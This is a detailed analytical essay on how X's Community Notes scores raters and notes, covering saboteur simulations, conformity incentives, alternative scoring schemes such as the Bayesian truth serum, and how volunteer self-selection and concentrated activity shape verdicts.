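The helpfulness score judges raters against provisional verdicts that come from the pool's own ratings, with no outside standard. Those verdicts then determine whose ratings stay in the pool. This works as long as most people rate sensibly, because careless and hostile raters then stand out. If enough of the pool rates badly, those ratings shift the verdicts used to judge everyone.

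Truong and colleagues tested how many saboteurs it takes to defeat the filter, which compares raters with the consensus. They ran X's code on simulated data with 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, and matched the number of ratings per note and per person to the real program. They set each note's true helpfulness themselves, so they could check every decision. The saboteurs rated honestly except on notes that deserved to be shown, where they reversed their rating. As saboteurs became more common, the filter at first got better at removing them. When they reached about 12% of raters, it stopped working because they had shifted the consensus, and the code then selected only unhelpful notes to show.

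Part of the reason is how a valid rating is defined. When saboteurs pull a good note below the 0.40 threshold, it becomes undecided, and undecided notes produce no valid ratings, so the saboteurs' ratings of that note don't count against them. These saboteurs also acted independently, so a check for coordination would have found little. In a second set of runs, the saboteurs attacked only notes that leaned one way. When they made up about 20% of raters, they suppressed every helpful note on that side and left the other side's notes untouched. When honest raters were polarized or selective about what they rated, as few as 5% could be enough.

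Real saboteurs would be less consistent than simulated ones, and the 12% figure comes from a single run at each setting with no polarization. Twelve percent of the raters in X's June 2025 data would be about 138,000 people, more than in any known campaign. But ratings are concentrated among the most active raters, so if the share of ratings matters more than the share of people, roughly 22,000 members of the most active tenth could supply 12% of all ratings.

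The loop protects a political minority in a way that an ordinary majority vote would not. If two camps disagree about a note, bridging usually leaves it undecided, so neither camp gains or loses a match. People lose matches when they reject notes that both camps accept. This protection covers only the main line of disagreement, though, and people can hold minority views that have nothing to do with that line.

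Imagine 100 raters, split evenly between the two camps. In both camps, most people think a small factual slip deserves a note, and the rest think only serious errors do. Everyone agrees about the serious errors, which account for half of the notes that could get a verdict. With the simplifications used earlier (a global intercept of 0.2 and rater intercepts of zero), the notes about small slips fare like this:

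| Invented pool | Intercept in first fit | Raters removed | Intercept in second fit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 want notes on small slips, 25 don't | 0.48 | The 25, who match only half the verdicts | 0.70 | Helpful |
| 60 want notes on small slips, 40 don't | 0.35 | None | 0.35 | Needs More Ratings |

In the first pool, the notes start with 75% approval and end with 100%, though nobody has changed their mind. In the second pool, the notes never reach a verdict, so the dissenters keep perfect records and stay. A difference of 15 people out of 100 determines whether the pool produces a unanimous result or none, and chance or self-selection could easily produce a difference of that size.

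X can also change the verdicts by changing the rules. In February 2025 Community Notes added a rule that marks a note Not Helpful when raters on both sides score it poorly, with at least three raters on each side and an average of 0.3 or less. Raters who had marked such notes Not Helpful could then get matches that the earlier rules would not have given them, and those who had approved of the notes could get misses.

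Raters can check the date of old bombing footage by following a note's link, so evidence from outside the pool limits how far the loop can drift. Raters who keep getting such facts wrong are probably worse judges. The 25 dissenters on whether small slips deserve a note were not wrong about any fact, but the filter still removed them. It would also remove people who disagreed with a consultation's majority about how blunt a chatbot should be.

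## Whether rewarding agreement makes raters conform

Contributors can earn the five points that unlock writing, and keep their ratings counting, by rating notes the way they expect everyone else to. Social Media Today described the incentive similarly and thought it would help keep out people pushing their own bias. It could also discourage honest disagreement, because someone who thinks a note is wrong but expects it to be rated Helpful can gain only by marking it Helpful too.

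Alimohammadi and colleagues concluded from the public data that after Twitter introduced rating impact, raters on the smaller side of the main line of disagreement drifted toward the larger side. Their figures do show a change in late 2022, but their case that rating impact caused it is much weaker, largely because Twitter had exempted the people whose behavior they tracked.

### What changed in late 2022

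The study uses ratings from June 2022 to May 2023 and compares the periods before and after October 1, 2022. X does not publish rater factors, the numbers that place each person on the main line of disagreement, so the researchers ran X's open-source code once for every week, using all the ratings up to that point. They kept the larger group of raters on the negative side in every run and called the others the minority. These raters are a minority within Community Notes, but not necessarily among voters or X users.

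| Measure | Before October 1 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Raters on the minority side | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| Minority raters' average distance from the center | 0.522 | 0.413 |
| Correlation between viewpoint match and rating, 1,202 continuing raters | 0.792 | 0.525 |
| Posts whose first note became Helpful, controversial topics | 6.1% | 12.6% |
| Posts whose first note became Helpful, uncontroversial topics | 6.2% | 19.9% |
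| Squared error in predicting the next week's ratings | 0.093 | 0.163 |

Viewpoint match is the rater's factor multiplied by the note's factor, so it is high when both are on the same side. It predicted a continuing rater's choices very well before October and much less well afterward. When the researchers shuffled the ratings between the two periods 1,000 times, a drop that large almost never occurred (p = 0.004). Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the drop, though the test cannot identify the cause.

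The Helpful rate rose on both controversial and uncontroversial topics. In a comparison limited to 12 weeks on either side of the cutoff, it rose 8.8 percentage points more on uncontroversial topics (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 16.1). The sorting into topics was rough. The main classifier left 64% of notes without a topic, and when it assigned one, it agreed with two language-model classifiers only about 11% of the time. The list of controversial topics includes the rivalry between the footballers Messi and Ronaldo, while climate change counts as uncontroversial. Still, the rate also rose more on uncontroversial topics under the other classifiers, and more for uncontroversial notes when the researchers defined controversy by the notes' factors instead of their subjects.

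Minority raters also seem to have shifted away from controversial notes. Among 1,052 people active before October, the share of minority raters' activity that went to these notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to everyone else's. Minority raters did not rate less overall. Their total activity rose by an estimated 14% relative to everyone else's, though this rise could be chance.

### A model of conforming raters

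To explain these patterns, Alimohammadi and colleagues model a rater who wants to report her own judgment of a note and also to match the outcome she expects. If missing either target costs her the square of the distance, her best report is a weighted average:

report = w × own judgment + (1 − w) × expected outcome

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and a fully honest rater has w = 1. Suppose a rater follows a note's link and finds that the source contradicts the note. On the scale from 0 (Not Helpful) to 1 (Helpful), her honest rating of the note would be 0.1, but she expects the note's outcome to be 0.9.

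| Weight on own judgment | Report | Nearest rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.18 | Not Helpful |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | Somewhat Helpful |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | Helpful |

The researchers assume that people put less weight on their own judgment as a note becomes more controversial. This is debatable because contested notes often stay undecided, and an undecided note changes nobody's score. A rater who cares only about their score has more reason to conform on a note that is sure to pass than on one that will probably stay undecided.

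Their theorems describe what the rating equation recovers from honest and from conforming raters. If everyone is honest, the estimate of each note's helpfulness approaches the true value as the numbers of raters and notes grow without limit. This holds only if people judge notes as the equation assumes, disagreeing along a single line and with errors that are independent from rater to rater. The analyst must also know the raters' average position, and every possible pairing of rater and note must be equally likely to appear in the data. X's data fail that last condition because people who follow a post's author are much more likely than others to rate a note on it, so even the result for honest raters describes an idealized program.

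If raters conform, the estimate for at least one note settles on a wrong value. Adding raters does not correct the error, because they all lean toward the same expected outcome. The error depends on the gap between that outcome and the note's real merit, so by the same equations, conformity does not distort a note's score when raters expect exactly the outcome it deserves.

Conformity also distorts where the program places the raters themselves. On average:

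estimated factor = w × true factor + (1 − w) × average factor of all raters

Here w is an average over notes that gives polarizing notes more weight, and the majority is positive in this part of the paper. If the average factor is 0.2 and w is 0.6, a minority rater whose true position is −0.5 appears at −0.22. One whose true position is −0.1 appears at +0.02, so the program counts her as part of the majority. The same happens to anyone between about −0.13 and zero. The minority therefore looks smaller and more moderate than it is, which matches the first two rows of the results table.

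That match is the model's best support, but the theorems assume that people conform. Only the data can show whether they conformed and whether rating impact was the reason.

### Whether rating impact caused the change

Existing contributors were exempt from the rating test until December 21, according to the December announcement that BGR quoted, but Alimohammadi and colleagues treat them as exposed from October 1, which they call a conservative cutoff. The twelve weeks from October 1, when minority raters were moving away from controversial notes, end on December 24, so the test applied to them for only the last few days. The correlation for the 1,202 continuing raters covers ratings up to January 1, which includes only 11 days after the test was extended to existing contributors.

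The paper's comparison of early and new users has the same problem. Between October and January, people who had been active before October moved toward the majority by 0.049 on average, while those who joined from October on barely moved (0.003 the other way). The researchers take this as a sign that experiencing the policy change made early users strategic. But the newcomers were the ones who had to earn their points during those months. Early users' factors are also calculated from every rating they had ever made, so a few days of changed behavior in late December could hardly have shifted those factors.

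About 50% of the newcomers were on the minority side, compared with 31% of early users. If the newcomers had conformed from their first rating, which could explain why they showed no shift, one would expect most of them to be on the majority side. But they may have held different views from early users, so the comparison doesn't clearly show whether they conformed.

There may still have been an early effect. The December announcement mentions rating impact that existing contributors had already earned, so Twitter was scoring them too. Some may have cared about the score itself or guessed that the rule would later apply to them. The gap between topics also grew, from 8.8 points in the first 12 weeks to 11.9 in weeks 13 to 26, when the test applied to everybody. This growth is consistent with a delayed effect, but the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap almost entirely.

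Agreement with outcomes probably already mattered before October. Community Notes' documentation has separate rules for the rater helpfulness score for notes from before and after May 18, 2022, which suggests that the program was already using the score to discard ratings that spring. If so, rating impact added a second reward for agreement, and ratings from before October do not show how people rate when nobody checks their record.

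Several other things changed at around the same time:

| Change | When | How the study deals with it |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter admitted larger groups of newcomers | From September 2022 | Follows people active before October and compares them with newcomers |
| Twitter opened notes to all US users | Early October | No separate test |
| Twitter relaxed the definition of Helpful | Around October | Mentions it in a footnote and compares topics with each other |
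| Elon Musk took over the company | Late October | No separate test |
| Twitter changed scoring to catch more low-quality notes | Weeks after the takeover | Uses one version of the code to estimate factors, but not to assign verdicts |

The public launch is the hardest of these to separate from rating impact. Poynter (2022) described notes appearing under posts by politicians, comedians and billionaires after Twitter opened the tool to US users in early October. In one of the study's tests, the distribution of raters abruptly became less two-sided in the first week after the cutoff. Alimohammadi and colleagues attribute this change to rating impact, but the launch came at nearly the same time and affected every contributor, including the exempt ones.

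Following the same people over time keeps newcomers out of the comparison, but it doesn't control for changes in the notes available to rate. If a contributor saw mostly election notes in September and mostly notes on doctored photos in October, her ratings would depend less on her viewpoint even if she judged every note the same way. None of the study's tests of the correlation holds the mix of notes constant. The factors are also relative positions, as the appendix acknowledges, so a person's factor can change because other people joined.

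The looser definition of Helpful affects the comparison between controversial and uncontroversial topics, because the researchers' method cancels out the change only if it raised the Helpful rate by the same number of points on both. Suppose 12 in every 100 uncontroversial notes had scored just below the old threshold, but only 5 in every 100 controversial ones. Lowering the threshold would then raise the Helpful rate by seven points more for uncontroversial notes, even if nobody rated differently. However, a lower threshold cannot explain a fall, and the Helpful rate for controversial notes fell from 14.3% to 8.0% under the definition based on note factors. The 14.3% figure is based on few notes and has a confidence interval of about 7% to 33%.

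The scoring change after the takeover adds to the uncertainty. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Praises Improved ‘Community Notes’ as Community Flags His Fake News* reported that the change would also restrict people who often wrote low-quality notes. That could have changed both which notes were written and which became Helpful.

The rise in prediction error is the weakest evidence for conformity. If raters were moving toward a shared forecast, their ratings should become more alike and, if anything, easier to predict. An influx of new raters with short rating histories would make prediction harder whether or not anyone conformed.

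The public data would allow a better test. The December extension took writing access away only from existing contributors with low scores. If the rule causes conformity, people who had just lost access should start agreeing with outcomes more often than similar people who kept it, and newcomers should become more independent once they have their five points. Until someone runs such tests, it is reasonable to suspect that rating impact causes conformity, but the study's before-and-after figures do not establish it.

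### When agreement is a fair target

X defends the score as a measure of how well raters identify notes that both sides will accept or reject, rather than how often they side with the majority. Bridging usually leaves partisan notes undecided, so a rater in the minority gains nothing by approving those that favor the majority.

On this view, raters' movement toward the center is good because it means they have learned to judge a note by its source and wording instead of the side it favors. The 2022 figures are consistent with both this learning and conformity, since either would bring rater factors closer to zero and weaken the link between viewpoint and rating.

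A rater who predicts other people's reactions may be using what she knows about a note or withholding it. Suppose one rater likes a note but marks it Somewhat Helpful because a sneering phrase would put off readers on the other side. Her rating reflects a real flaw. Another rater finds that the source contradicts the note, but marks it Helpful because she expects everyone else to. She has withheld the most useful thing anyone knew about it. Both ratings count equally toward the raters' scores if they match the outcomes. Rewarding agreement does the most damage when one rater has checked something that the others haven't.

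In their interview, Baxter and colleagues say that raters have "skin in the game" because ratings decide which notes appear, which gives raters a reason to state their actual view rather than conform. This is true, and one vote sometimes matters, since about ten ratings can be enough to publish a note. But a vote matters most when the outcome is close. A rater who expects to be heavily outvoted has little chance of changing the result and can be fairly sure which answer will earn the point, so the pressure to conform is greatest on a dissenter who is nearly alone, even when she is right.

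A participant in a consultation on AI behavior may prefer one answer but expect most people to accept a different one. For example, they may want a chatbot to give a frightened patient blunt survival odds, while knowing that most people would find this cruel. Both the preference and the prediction could be useful to an organizer. But if participants gain influence by matching the result, some will give their prediction when asked for their preference, and the organizer will not be able to tell which ones.

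### Weighting raters by how predictable they are

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose an alternative that does not score people by their agreement with verdicts. Their program fits the usual rating equation and measures how far each person's ratings fall from the equation's predictions, given that person's leniency and viewpoint. It then fits the equation again with these weights:

weight = 1 / average squared error

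A rater whose ratings typically differ from the prediction by 0.1 gets a weight of 100, while one whose ratings differ by 0.5 gets a weight of 4. Statisticians call this inverse-variance weighting. A minority rater who reliably dislikes the majority's notes is easy to predict, so she keeps her influence. If raters are honest, the equation is correct and there are very many ratings, no other weights give a more precise estimate of a note's helpfulness.

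The researchers tested the method on a year of ratings from mid-2023 to mid-2024, each week predicting the next week's ratings. The mean error was 5.73% lower than with the unweighted equation and the median error was 27.99% lower, so typical predictions improved a lot but large errors remained. The researchers compared the method with a single unweighted fit to notes with at least five ratings and raters with at least ten. That fit did not include the filter on helpfulness scores, so the result does not show that the weights work better than the 0.66 pass mark.

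A larger problem is that the method protects only the dissent that the equation can represent. In the previous section's invented pool, the 25 dissenters on small factual slips were spread evenly over both camps, so the single line of disagreement could not account for them. With the same simplifications as before, the weights come out like this:

| Raters | Average squared error | Weight |
|---|---|---|
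| 75 who want notes on small slips | 0.057 | 17.5 |
| 25 who don't | 0.235 | 4.3 |

Each of the 25 dissenters counts about a quarter as much as each of the other raters, although they all apply their standard with perfect consistency. Weighted approval of the notes on small slips rises from 75% to about 93%, compared with 100% under the existing filter. Adding more lines of disagreement to the equation could help if there are enough ratings to estimate them.

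A rater's predictability is also a poor measure of how carefully they rate. Suppose a careful rater marks the better half of notes Helpful 70% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. Her ratings vary around the equation's predictions, with an average squared error of 0.21. Another rater marks every note Helpful without reading it. Once the equation allows for his leniency, its predictions for him are off by only 0.2 on each note, an average squared error of 0.04, so he gets about five times her weight.

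Someone who votes with the expected outcome is also easy to predict, so the method may not remove the reason to conform. Alimohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that it would make people honest, since their theorem assumes honesty. They also measure success by how well they can forecast what this pool will say next week, which does not show whether the notes the pool approves are more accurate.

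### Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

Another line of research tries to reward honesty directly. Peer-prediction methods, which go back to a 2005 article by Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser, score a person by how well her report predicts another person's report. Suppose the organizer knows from experience that when one rater finds a note helpful, a randomly chosen second rater has a 70% chance of rating it Helpful, and that when the first rater doesn't, the chance is 30%. The organizer treats a Helpful report as a 70% forecast that the second rater will report Helpful and a Not Helpful report as a 30% forecast, then penalizes the forecast's squared error.

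If the other rater is honest, a rater who finds the note helpful has an expected penalty of 0.21 for saying so and 0.37 for reporting Not Helpful, so honesty is her best choice. But if everyone agrees to mark every note Helpful without reading it, the penalty falls to 0.09, which is lower than it ever is with honest reporting. The method also requires the organizer to know the percentages beforehand.

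The economist Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, does without that knowledge by asking an extra question. Each person gives her own answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. An answer earns points if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

score = ln(actual share / average predicted share)

(The average here is a geometric one.) An invented note with 100 raters shows how this differs from rating impact:

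| Answer | Actual share | Average predicted share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 60% | 75% | −0.22 |
| Not Helpful | 40% | 25% | +0.47 |

Most people marked the note Helpful, but the 40 who marked it Not Helpful score higher because there were more of them than expected. If the note had ended with Helpful status, each of those 40 would have lost a point of rating impact. A separate part of Prelec's score rewards accurate predictions, so that people take the second question seriously.

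The reasoning is that people treat their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. Someone who dislikes a note tends to think that dislike is more widespread than other people realize. To her, her true opinion seems the one most likely to turn out surprisingly common, so she expects to do best by giving it honestly. Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by lying while the others tell the truth. The proof assumes a large group whose members start from the same background beliefs and differ only in their own opinions.

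Those assumptions would fit Community Notes poorly. When a note has only ten or so ratings, a single answer shifts the actual share by about ten percentage points. The second question would also add work for volunteers. An organized group could mark a good note Not Helpful while predicting that almost nobody would, which would make its answer look more surprising. Its members would lose some points for bad predictions but might well accept that.

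Even a truth serum that worked perfectly would only make people sincere. If 90% of raters honestly believe that two-year-old bombing footage is new, and raters predicted on average that 85% would say so, everyone in that 90% earns points for a wrong answer. To find out whether the approved notes are accurate, X would need a standard from outside the pool, such as professional fact-checkers reviewing a random sample of notes. For a question like how blunt a chatbot should be, reviewers would have nothing to check, and the organizer wants sincere opinions. The truth serum therefore suits such questions better than it suits fact-checking, if enough people answer each one.

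## Who volunteers, and how few people do most of the rating

Even if every rater were sincere, the verdicts would depend on who does the rating. Contributors to Community Notes select themselves by choosing whether to enroll, whether to keep contributing and which notes to rate. X publishes every rating under a pseudonymous ID, so outsiders can count each contributor's ratings. But it publishes nothing about contributors' age, sex, education or politics.

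### Who enrolls

In the updated version of *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025) counted about 1.41 million people who had rated or written at least one note by June 2026. Country is one of the few traits researchers can compare with X's user base, because European rules require X to report its user numbers by country. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found a correlation of 0.82 between the number of active users in a European Union country and the number of contributors there. Much of that correlation is probably due to country size, since Germany would have more users and contributors than Malta even if German users were half as likely as Maltese users to enroll.

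A survey could measure the other traits. Princeton University's *Part II*, a consent form for US contributors, describes a study that pays people $10 to answer questions about themselves and current events and to share data from their X accounts, including the accounts they follow and the posts they have liked. The researchers then match the answers to each person's public rating record, so the study could show how contributors' politics relate to their ratings. Its results do not appear to be public yet, and neither do those of *Your Experience with Community Notes on X*, a questionnaire from the French research laboratory LITEM about why people rate notes.

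The Princeton results will have their own selection problem. One version of Princeton University's form requires at least one note or eight ratings, which excludes many of the least active contributors. Participants must also be willing to give a university their account data for $10, and contributors who distrust institutions may be the least likely to agree.

### Who keeps going

Most raters have rated few notes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that by March 2025 the median rater had rated 29 notes and the average rater 117.5, while 28.6% had rated fewer than ten. Among people with more than one rating, 82.6% had at least six months between their first and last, which the researchers interpret as sustained engagement. But two ratings seven months apart would meet that standard. The 40.2% who averaged more than one rating a week are better evidence of a lasting habit.

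Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues report that about 605,000 people, or 43% of everyone who has ever taken part, rate at least one note in a month. Enrollment keeps growing, but *The Trust-Consensus Paradox* (De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025), an analysis for the research organization ISD, found that the numbers of monthly raters and ratings had been roughly flat for two years. Totals from other papers also show little change, with contributors adding about 5.4 million ratings a month between March and December 2025 and about 5.2 million a month from then until June 2026.

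The public record says more about how long writers stay. About 40,000 people write a note in a given month, and newer writers leave sooner:

| First note written | Still writing a year later |
|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 46% |
| Second half of 2023 | 40% |
| First half of 2024 | 34% |
| Second half of 2024 | 31% |

During the rapid expansion of 2023 and 2024, new writers more than replaced those who left. X has now opened the program worldwide, so it can no longer make up for departures by adding countries. Indicator (2025) reported that contributors wrote 26% fewer notes in the first ten months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024, while the number of monthly writers fell by only 8.4%, so the average active writer wrote about a fifth less. The number of people writing notes in Japanese, however, rose by 8%.

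Most writers never see their notes published, which may be one reason they leave. However, the 5% boost that Indicator found from a first published note is uncertain. In their updated analysis, Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues put the gain at 9.6 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 23.5, so publication may make no difference. When a fault in May 2025 briefly stopped X from showing any notes, the number of contributors fell to 57% of its usual level, so more than half evidently continued without seeing notes published or hadn't noticed the fault.

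Nobody has published comparable retention figures for raters, or shown whether the people who leave hold different views from those who stay. If moderates tire of the arguments sooner than partisans, the pool could become more partisan even if the mix of people enrolling does not change.

### How concentrated the work is

Nudo and colleagues found that about 20% of raters supply about 80% of all ratings, with a Gini coefficient of 0.78. The Gini coefficient measures how unequally a total is divided among a group. It is 0 if everyone gives the same number of ratings and approaches 1 if one person gives nearly all of them. It equals the average gap between the counts of two randomly chosen raters, divided by twice the average count. Raters in this data average about 140 ratings, so a coefficient of 0.78 means that two randomly chosen raters differ by about 220 ratings on average.

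The 80/20 split understates the inequality. If ratings were spread evenly within the most active fifth of raters and evenly among everyone else, the Gini coefficient would be only 0.60. The real figure is higher because a few people in the most active fifth rate far more than the rest of that group. *Two Fault Lines*, a study from September 2026, reports that the top 1% of raters gave 23.1% of ratings. That is about 10,700 people, who averaged roughly 4,600 ratings each.

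*Two Fault Lines* gives a lower Gini coefficient, 0.718, but it dropped anyone with fewer than ten ratings, as X's own model does. Nudo and colleagues included everyone who had ever rated a note, up to December 2025, while the later study used data up to June 2026. Excluding the least active people makes the rest look more equal, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the work has become more evenly spread. Of the 1.41 million people who had ever rated a note, about 1.07 million met the threshold. If the other 340,000 or so gave about four ratings each, including them would raise the coefficient to about 0.78, which would account for the whole difference.

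The yearly figures also suggest a stable pattern. Nudo and colleagues calculate a coefficient of 0.69 for 2021, when the program was a small pilot, then 0.78, 0.81, 0.79 and 0.79 for the following years. The busiest contributors did not lose influence as the program admitted hundreds of thousands of new people.

Writing is concentrated too. According to Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues, the top 1% of authors have written 36% of all Helpful notes since 2024, and the top 7.5% have written half. Some of those top authors are presumably automated, but writing was already concentrated before automated writers arrived. By March 2025, 1% of the contributors with writing access had written 31.2% of all proposed notes.

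A few enthusiasts do much of the work in many volunteer projects, and without them Community Notes would publish fewer notes. Whether relying on them biases the results depends on which notes they choose to rate and whether they judge notes differently from everyone else.

### What people choose to rate

Raters focus disproportionately on political posts. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti classify 65.2% of the posts with proposed notes as political, and these attract 76.6% of the ratings. But raters agree least on political notes. Around the 2024 US presidential election, 6.9% of election-related notes became Helpful, compared with 14.7% of all notes from the same weeks. For notes about scams, fraud and impersonation, the figure was 39%.

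Raters also keep returning to the same people's posts. Nudo and colleagues looked only at notes on posts by Republicans and Democrats, and counted how many different post authors each rater's ratings covered. They then shuffled the authors at random to see what chance alone would produce. Their fitted curves imply that someone with 500 ratings has rated notes on posts by about 234 authors, compared with 359 in the shuffled data.

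This could mean that raters seek out opponents, or that they rate whatever appears in their feeds and keep seeing the same authors. The shuffled data don't reflect which accounts each person follows, so a rater who mostly sees posts by a few dozen people could be assigned notes on posts by hundreds. The public data show which notes a person rated but not which ones they saw and skipped, so researchers can't tell whether a rater chose not to rate a note or never saw it.

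Difficulty also seems to affect which claims get rated. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026), cited by Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues, reports that claims which take more effort to research and refute are less likely to get ratings. On harder claims, raters were also slightly more likely to complain that a note missed key points, but no more likely to call it incorrect. This second result is weak because the effect is small and came from one of several complaints the researchers tested. Still, volunteers with a few spare minutes may plausibly prefer notes they can judge quickly.

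Partisan motives can have some benefit for the program. In a study that Mohammadi and colleagues review, people with strong political motives flagged twice as many posts as others, with no clear loss of quality. But writers mostly produce notes that their own side likes. *Two Fault Lines* places 71.2% of notes on the same side of the political line as their author, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This may be partly because people write and rate within the same topics.

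### The politics of the busiest raters

To estimate contributors' politics, Nudo and colleagues used 18.2 million ratings, about a tenth of the total, on notes under posts by people whom other researchers had labeled Republican or Democratic. When a note calls a Republican's post misleading, they treat a Helpful or Somewhat Helpful rating as a sign against Republicans and a Not Helpful rating as a sign in their favor. They treat notes on Democrats' posts in the same way, and reverse the signs when a note defends the post. Each person's leaning is then:

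leaning = (pro-Republican signs − pro-Democratic signs) / all signs

A rater's leaning runs from −1 (always on the Democrats' side) to +1 (always on the Republicans' side), and a sign against one party counts as a sign for the other. Suppose a rater has judged 30 notes that call Republicans' posts misleading and rated 25 of them Helpful. She has also judged ten notes that call Democrats' posts misleading and rated four of them Helpful. She has given nine pro-Republican signs (5 + 4) and 31 pro-Democratic ones (25 + 6), so her leaning is (9 − 31)/40, or −0.55.

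Among people with at least 30 such ratings, the average was −0.08, which is close to balanced. But the standard deviation was 0.69, which is very large on a scale from −1 to +1. Nudo and colleagues describe the distribution as roughly single-peaked, but a single-peaked distribution on this scale cannot have a standard deviation above 0.67. The near-zero average must come largely from opposing partisans canceling out rather than from a pool of moderates.

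The most active tenth looked even more divided. The researchers fitted two bell curves to each activity group and measured the distance between their peaks relative to their width, where a value above 2 means two distinct camps. The value was 2.80 in the least active tenth and 4.17 in the most active, which also leaned more Republican than the rest.

The busiest raters might look more Republican partly because they are stricter. The measure mixes leniency with partisanship, because notes don't fall evenly on the two parties. A study summarized in beSpacific's *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (2025) found that notes flagged 2.3 times as many Republican posts as Democratic ones. A rater with no political views who saw notes in that ratio would have a measured leaning of −0.39 if he marked every one Helpful, and +0.39 if he marked every one Not Helpful.

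Short records also blur the gap between the camps, because with only 30 ratings, chance alone spreads people's scores out. *Two Fault Lines*, which infers positions from the rating model instead of party labels, also finds two clear political camps only among raters with at least 50 ratings. But the paper acknowledges that this model pulls people with few ratings toward the center. There is good evidence that the busiest raters form two opposed camps. It is less clear whether occasional raters are more moderate or just harder to place.

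### Removing the busiest raters

Nudo and colleagues then tested how much the verdicts depend on these people. They ran X's published code on the full record, deleted every rating by the 10 busiest raters, and ran it again. They repeated this with larger groups, up to the busiest 10,000. X normally stops rescoring a note after two weeks, but they turned off that limit so that any verdict could change.

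Without the top 10 raters, 4,587 of the 152,565 Helpful notes (3.0%) lost that status, and 7,768 Not Helpful notes lost theirs. Without the top 10,000, the overlap with the original set of Not Helpful notes, meaning the share of notes Not Helpful in either run that were Not Helpful in both, fell to 69%. If both runs produced equally many Not Helpful notes, about 18% of the original ones were replaced by others.

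The 10,000 people are about 0.77% of the 1.3 million raters. The paper gives 0.007%, apparently because it printed the fraction 0.0077 with a percent sign. The result is less surprising at the correct percentage. In the June 2026 data, a group of about this size gave more than a fifth of all ratings. We should expect a system that loses a fifth of its data to change some of its answers, whoever supplied that data.

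Nudo and colleagues do not report a control test that deletes the same number of ratings at random. Random deletion would certainly cause some of the same drop in overlap, because many Not Helpful notes have barely more than the minimum of five ratings. If a fifth of all ratings were deleted at random, 34% of the notes with exactly six ratings would fall below the minimum. Having so few ratings to spare may be why the overlap fell furthest for Not Helpful notes, which need fewer ratings than Helpful ones.

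The result for the top 10 raters is harder to explain this way, because ten people can account for only a small share of the ratings. But they may have rated many notes that were close to a threshold, where losing almost anyone's rating would change the outcome. A stronger test would delete equally many random ratings from the same notes and check whether the notes that lost their status favored one party. Until that is done, the experiment is good evidence that many verdicts have only narrow support, but weaker evidence that the busiest raters push verdicts toward their own politics.

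A more realistic worry is that some of the busiest raters rate in bad faith, since the live scorer would not suddenly lose their votes. Simulations by Truong and colleagues suggest that a small biased minority can hold back good notes. Nudo and colleagues suggest capping how much each person's activity counts, or giving hyperactive raters less weight. Either would make the program less dependent on a few people, but X would then need more ratings from everyone else to reach the same number of verdicts.

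### What bridging can and cannot repair

Bridging is meant to stop the larger camp from winning just because it is larger, so it should correct some of the effects of self-selection. How well it does so depends on whether the model has learned the divide between the camps.

In an invented example, everyone on one side of a divide marks a note Helpful and everyone on the other side marks it Not Helpful. With the simplifications used earlier (a global intercept of 0.2, rater intercepts of zero and the penalty counted once per rating), the note's intercept depends on the mix of raters as follows. The last column assumes that the divide is unrelated to the line the model has learned.

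| Raters on the approving side | Intercept if the model has learned the divide | Intercept if it hasn't |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 60% | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| 70% | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| 90% | 0.24 | 0.61 |

If the model includes which side each rater is on, the note's intercept barely moves, however lopsided the pool is. It stays below 0.40, so X doesn't show the note. Without that information, the larger side's approval raises the intercept as if it reflected quality, and the note passes once that side makes up 66% of the raters. Volunteering can easily produce a majority that large even if the general population is evenly split.

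For mainstream politics, the Community Notes model seems to correct fairly well for a lopsided pool of volunteers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti estimated the politics of X accounts in 13 countries from the members of parliament they follow, and compared the estimates with the scale that the model learns from ratings. For two annotated accounts whose notes fall on opposite sides of that scale, the estimates put the accounts in the right order about 81% of the time on average, from 73% in Israel to 85% in Poland. In Japan and Brazil, the scale reflects attitudes toward elites as well as left and right. Having too many volunteers from one party should therefore do limited damage, as long as enough people from the other party also rate.

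But "enough" can be very few. In the 90% row of the table, the one opponent among ten raters keeps the note hidden. If she marks it Helpful instead, the intercept rises from 0.24 to 0.57 and the note passes. The model uses her rating to represent her whole side, although volunteering to check posts on X makes her unusual in at least one way. If conservatives who join trust newspapers more than other conservatives do, or progressives who join are more combative than other progressives, bridging will find common ground between two unrepresentative groups.

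X's main model can also miss an entire kind of disagreement because it has only one line. *Two Fault Lines* tested whether more lines would help by training models on 98% of the ratings and having them predict the other 2%. The first line reduced the typical error (root mean squared error) from 0.377 to 0.309, the second reduced it to 0.290, and a third made almost no difference. When the researchers scrambled the ratings, a model with two lines predicted no better than one with none, so the second line reflects a real pattern.

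They also tested whether the second line merely reflected topic. They learned each rater's positions on the two lines from eight other topics, then used those positions to predict ratings on COVID and Ukraine. The second line improved the predictions on both topics, and by more than the first line did. People therefore seem to carry a second viewpoint from one subject to another.

The study interprets that viewpoint as trust in institutions, because notes on COVID and Ukraine sit furthest out along the second line. This interpretation is less certain, because nobody asked the raters how much they trust institutions, and part of the line may reflect region, language or how generously people rate. The second line from the cross-topic test also matched the main model's only weakly.

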